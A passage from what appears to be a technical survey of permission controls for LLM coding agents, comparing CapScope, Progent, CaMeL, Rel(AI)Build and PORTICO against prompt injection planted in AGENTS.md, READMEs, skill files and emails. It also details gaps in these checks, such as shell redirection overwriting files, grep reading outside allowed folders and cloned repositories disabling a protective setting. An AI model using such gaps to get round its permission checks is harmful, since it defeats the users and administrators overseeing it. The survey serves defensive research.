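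They do not explain why this happened only with AGENTS.md. Timing is probably part of the reason. The text of AGENTS.md is already in context when the orchestrator divides up the work and requests permissions, whereas test output reaches the runner or the verifier after the harness has fixed that agent's permissions.

Timing doesn't explain why attacks in the README and the skill file never succeeded under CapScope, since the orchestrator normally reads those files too. AGENTS.md may have been more persuasive, because its purpose is to tell agents what to do. Under the task-specific global policy, attacks in AGENTS.md succeeded in 11 of 15 runs, compared with 7 of 15 for both the README and the skill file. Chance may also account for some of the difference under CapScope, where only three attacks succeeded.

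A harness could reduce this risk by fixing each role's permissions at the same time as the ceiling, before the orchestrator reads AGENTS.md. The orchestrator could not then use what it learned about the project to adjust a sub-agent's permissions, so more repairs might fail.

### What the check does not cover

Bouras and colleagues describe CapScope as a reference monitor, a component that checks each requested access against rules kept elsewhere. Unlike a program in a pure capability system, CapScope's model can name any file, and the harness looks up whether that agent may use it. The name and the authority are separate, as they were for Hardy's compiler, but CapScope checks the requesting agent's permissions, not the whole account's.

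As a result, the harness checks a path and the tool then looks it up again. CodeAnt exploited this kind of gap in Claude Code. The CapScope experiment didn't test for it.

Shell commands leave larger gaps. `pytest` runs code from the repository, and CapScope cannot control that code once the command starts. CapScope also ignores redirections when it compares a command with an agent's permissions. Without a sandbox, a runner that has no Write capability could still overwrite a file by redirecting an allowed command's output to it.

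CapScope does not protect confidentiality either. Its Read permissions apply to the dedicated file-reading tool, but search commands such as `grep` can look outside the permitted folders. An agent that may read one file and write another can also copy a secret from the first to the second.

A process sandbox can close much of this gap, particularly if each sub-agent has its own limits. For example, the runner's sandbox could make the source folder read-only, while the patcher's could leave it writable.

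### Progent's changing policy

CapScope's ceiling changes only if the user approves an addition. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the user's request but lets a model revise the permissions during the task. The model first writes a policy, a list of rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The model may propose a different policy after the agent learns something new.

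A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two versions. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. An administrator or user can decide in advance to approve all expansions, refuse them all or review each one.

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires posting a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account, so the policy must expand. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to that recipient. One of the recent messages then contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction causes the model that writes the policy to propose allowing the forwarding,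 the solver identifies the change as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

Progent was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while encountering text planted to mislead them. With GPT-4o as the model, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. That test approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user, so nobody acted on the solver's warnings and the 1.0% is weak evidence of the solver's value. With the first policy and no updates, the rate was 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules written before the agent had read anything. Human review brought the rate to zero, and only 6% of the proposed updates needed approval.

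A policy based on the request was far less effective in the CapScope experiment, where it still let 33 of 75 attacks run. The tasks probably explain the difference. An agent that summarises email does not need to send any, so a good policy removes the tool that the attacker wants. An agent that repairs code has to write files and run commands, which an attacker also needs to do.

Shi, He and colleagues connected Progent to OpenHands, a coding agent, but tested the combination on AgentDojo's tasks. They ran Progent as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, where it cannot check the agent's built-in tools, which usually include the shell and file editor in a coding agent. Progent can also run inside the harness and cover those tools. It can give each sub-agent its own policy, though the multi-agent test used one policy for all of them.

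*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could lead Progent to relax its policy. With the solver, such a change needs the user's approval, but this doesn't help a user who approves without reading.

### CaMeL's fixed plan

CaMeL, introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, fixes the agent's plan as well as its permissions. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that a planning model receives the trusted request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. A separate, quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text for the program to use. Planted text can change a value, such as an email address, but cannot add a step to the plan.

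A false value can still do harm if the next step uses it as the recipient of money or a document. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against a policy at every tool call. It calls the records capabilities, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) quotes CaMeL as defining as tags on individual values, not permissions to read a folder or run a command. The tags let CaMeL restrict where private data goes, which CapScope is not designed to do.

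According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL was substantially more secure on AgentDojo than filtering the available tools or prompting the model to resist planted text, with a modest loss of usefulness. The evaluation did not include coding.

Coding is also a poor fit for a fixed plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the method cannot handle tasks in which untrusted data specifies the necessary actions. Following a project's setup instructions is one such task. For a bug fix, the planner could write a general routine that runs the tests, obtains a patch from the quarantined model and applies it. But planted text could then influence the patch, and the tags would not distinguish it from a harmless one, because every patch based on the repository's code would be tagged as coming from an untrusted source.

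### Permission tiers set at installation

*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, June 2026) describes Rel(AI)Build, a design that fixes permissions even earlier, when an organisation installs an agent's definition. It assigns each agent to one of five tiers.

| Tier | Intended work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Exploration and review | No writing and no shell |
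| Scribe | Documentation and scanning | Writes only to declared paths, no shell |
| Operations | Git, builds and deployment | May write and use the shell |
| Specialist | Coding and analysis | May write and use the shell |
| Orchestrator | Coordination | Unrestricted tools |

If a definition requests a tool that its tier does not allow, installation fails. A list of forbidden commands and paths applies to every tier, including the orchestrator's, and hooks check commands against it while the agent works. Both checks are ordinary code, so planted text can't override them.

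The tiers are defined by role, regardless of the task. A specialist has the same permissions whether it is correcting a date calculation or replacing the login system. Someone who wants a test runner without write access has to leave the editing tools out of its definition, and even then it can change files through the shell.

Madatha tested the design with 10 altered files, 15 definitions that requested too much and 20 forbidden commands or paths, and the checks caught all 45. He says this shows only that the detectors recognise what he built them to recognise, and he didn't test attacks on a working agent. Enforcement after installation depends on the product. He reports that Claude Code applies an agent definition's list of tools when a session starts, while Codex, Kiro and others make little or no use of one. Those products may still have other permission rules or a sandbox.

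He also examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public GitHub repositories and found that fewer than 1% declared any limits on permissions, compared with about a third of GitHub workflow files. His method for detecting these declarations was error-prone, so the figure is only a rough estimate. Still, it suggests that a design that relies on developers to write their own limits will often have none to enforce.

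### Grants that end with the subtask

An agent can keep a permission it no longer needs within a single session. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses this with PORTICO, which withdraws a temporary permission when the subtask that justified it is finished.

In the paper's example, an agent adds a timeout option to one source file and has to carry the change into a second. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it requests the second file, PORTICO issues one handle for reading it and another for writing to it. Each handle is an opaque reference tied to one file, one action and one period of work. Once the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws both handles, and any later attempt to use them fails. If the agent requests an unrelated file of packaging notes at any stage, PORTICO issues no handle for it.

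PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse a permission after its subtask had ended. A version that issued the same permissions but never withdrew them allowed all ten. Both versions completed the same tasks, which shows that withdrawing permissions can block reuse without interrupting legitimate work. These ten controlled attempts don't measure how often real agents misuse old permissions.

PORTICO requires someone to write a contract for every task that lists the initial permissions, those the agent may request and the event that ends each grant. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests credentials limited to one task and has the same difficulty, since the researchers supplied the permitted actions and resources themselves.

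*Beyond OAuth* (2026) avoids the extra document by treating the user's request as the grant. If a user asks to transfer a quarter of one account's balance to another, the bank accepts that transfer, and any other call triggers a question to the user. This works when the request states the action exactly. "Fix the failing tests" doesn't specify a file or a command, so a coding agent needs something like CapScope's prediction, which will sometimes be wrong.

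| Design | When it fixes authority | Who or what can widen it | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapScope | Before the agent reads any file contents | The user, though not during the experiment | Attacks and repairs in 300 coding runs |
| Progent | Before the task, with updates during it | The user, or an automatic rule the user has chosen | Attacks and completed tasks, mostly on office-type work |
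| CaMeL | When the planner writes the program | Nothing in the untrusted data | Attacks and completed tasks on AgentDojo |
| Rel(AI)Build | When someone installs the agent's definition | Whoever controls the definitions and tiers | 45 deliberate violations, with no attacks on a running agent |
| PORTICO | In a contract before the task, with temporary grants during it | The contract's own rules | Reuse of expired permissions in controlled coding tasks |

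### Shipping products

No shipping coding agent appeared to do everything CapScope does as of late 2026. Kiro keeps a project's permission rules outside the repository, and administrators can set fixed rules for Claude Code, but neither product sets a new limit on permissions based on each request. CapScope is research code for Pi. To adopt its design, a harness needs a separate set of permissions for each agent and a hook that can block a tool call before it runs. Claude Code and Cursor both have hooks that can block commands, and Madatha uses them to enforce his list of forbidden commands. For CapScope, the hook would also have to identify which sub-agent made the call.

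Google's Gemini CLI comes closest, with an optional setting called Context-Aware Security in which a language model generates and enforces rules for tool use based on the user's prompt. CapScope instead leaves enforcement to ordinary code. Google's short description doesn't mention separate permissions for sub-agents. Gemini CLI's regular rules are static. According to its *Policy engine* in August 2026, users and administrators could write these rules, but policy files inside a project did not work yet.

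A cloned repository could also switch off the optional setting meant to protect against it, unless Google makes an exception for this key. According to Gemini CLI's settings reference in August, a project's settings override the user's. An administrator can keep the setting on by enabling it in the system settings, which take precedence over both.
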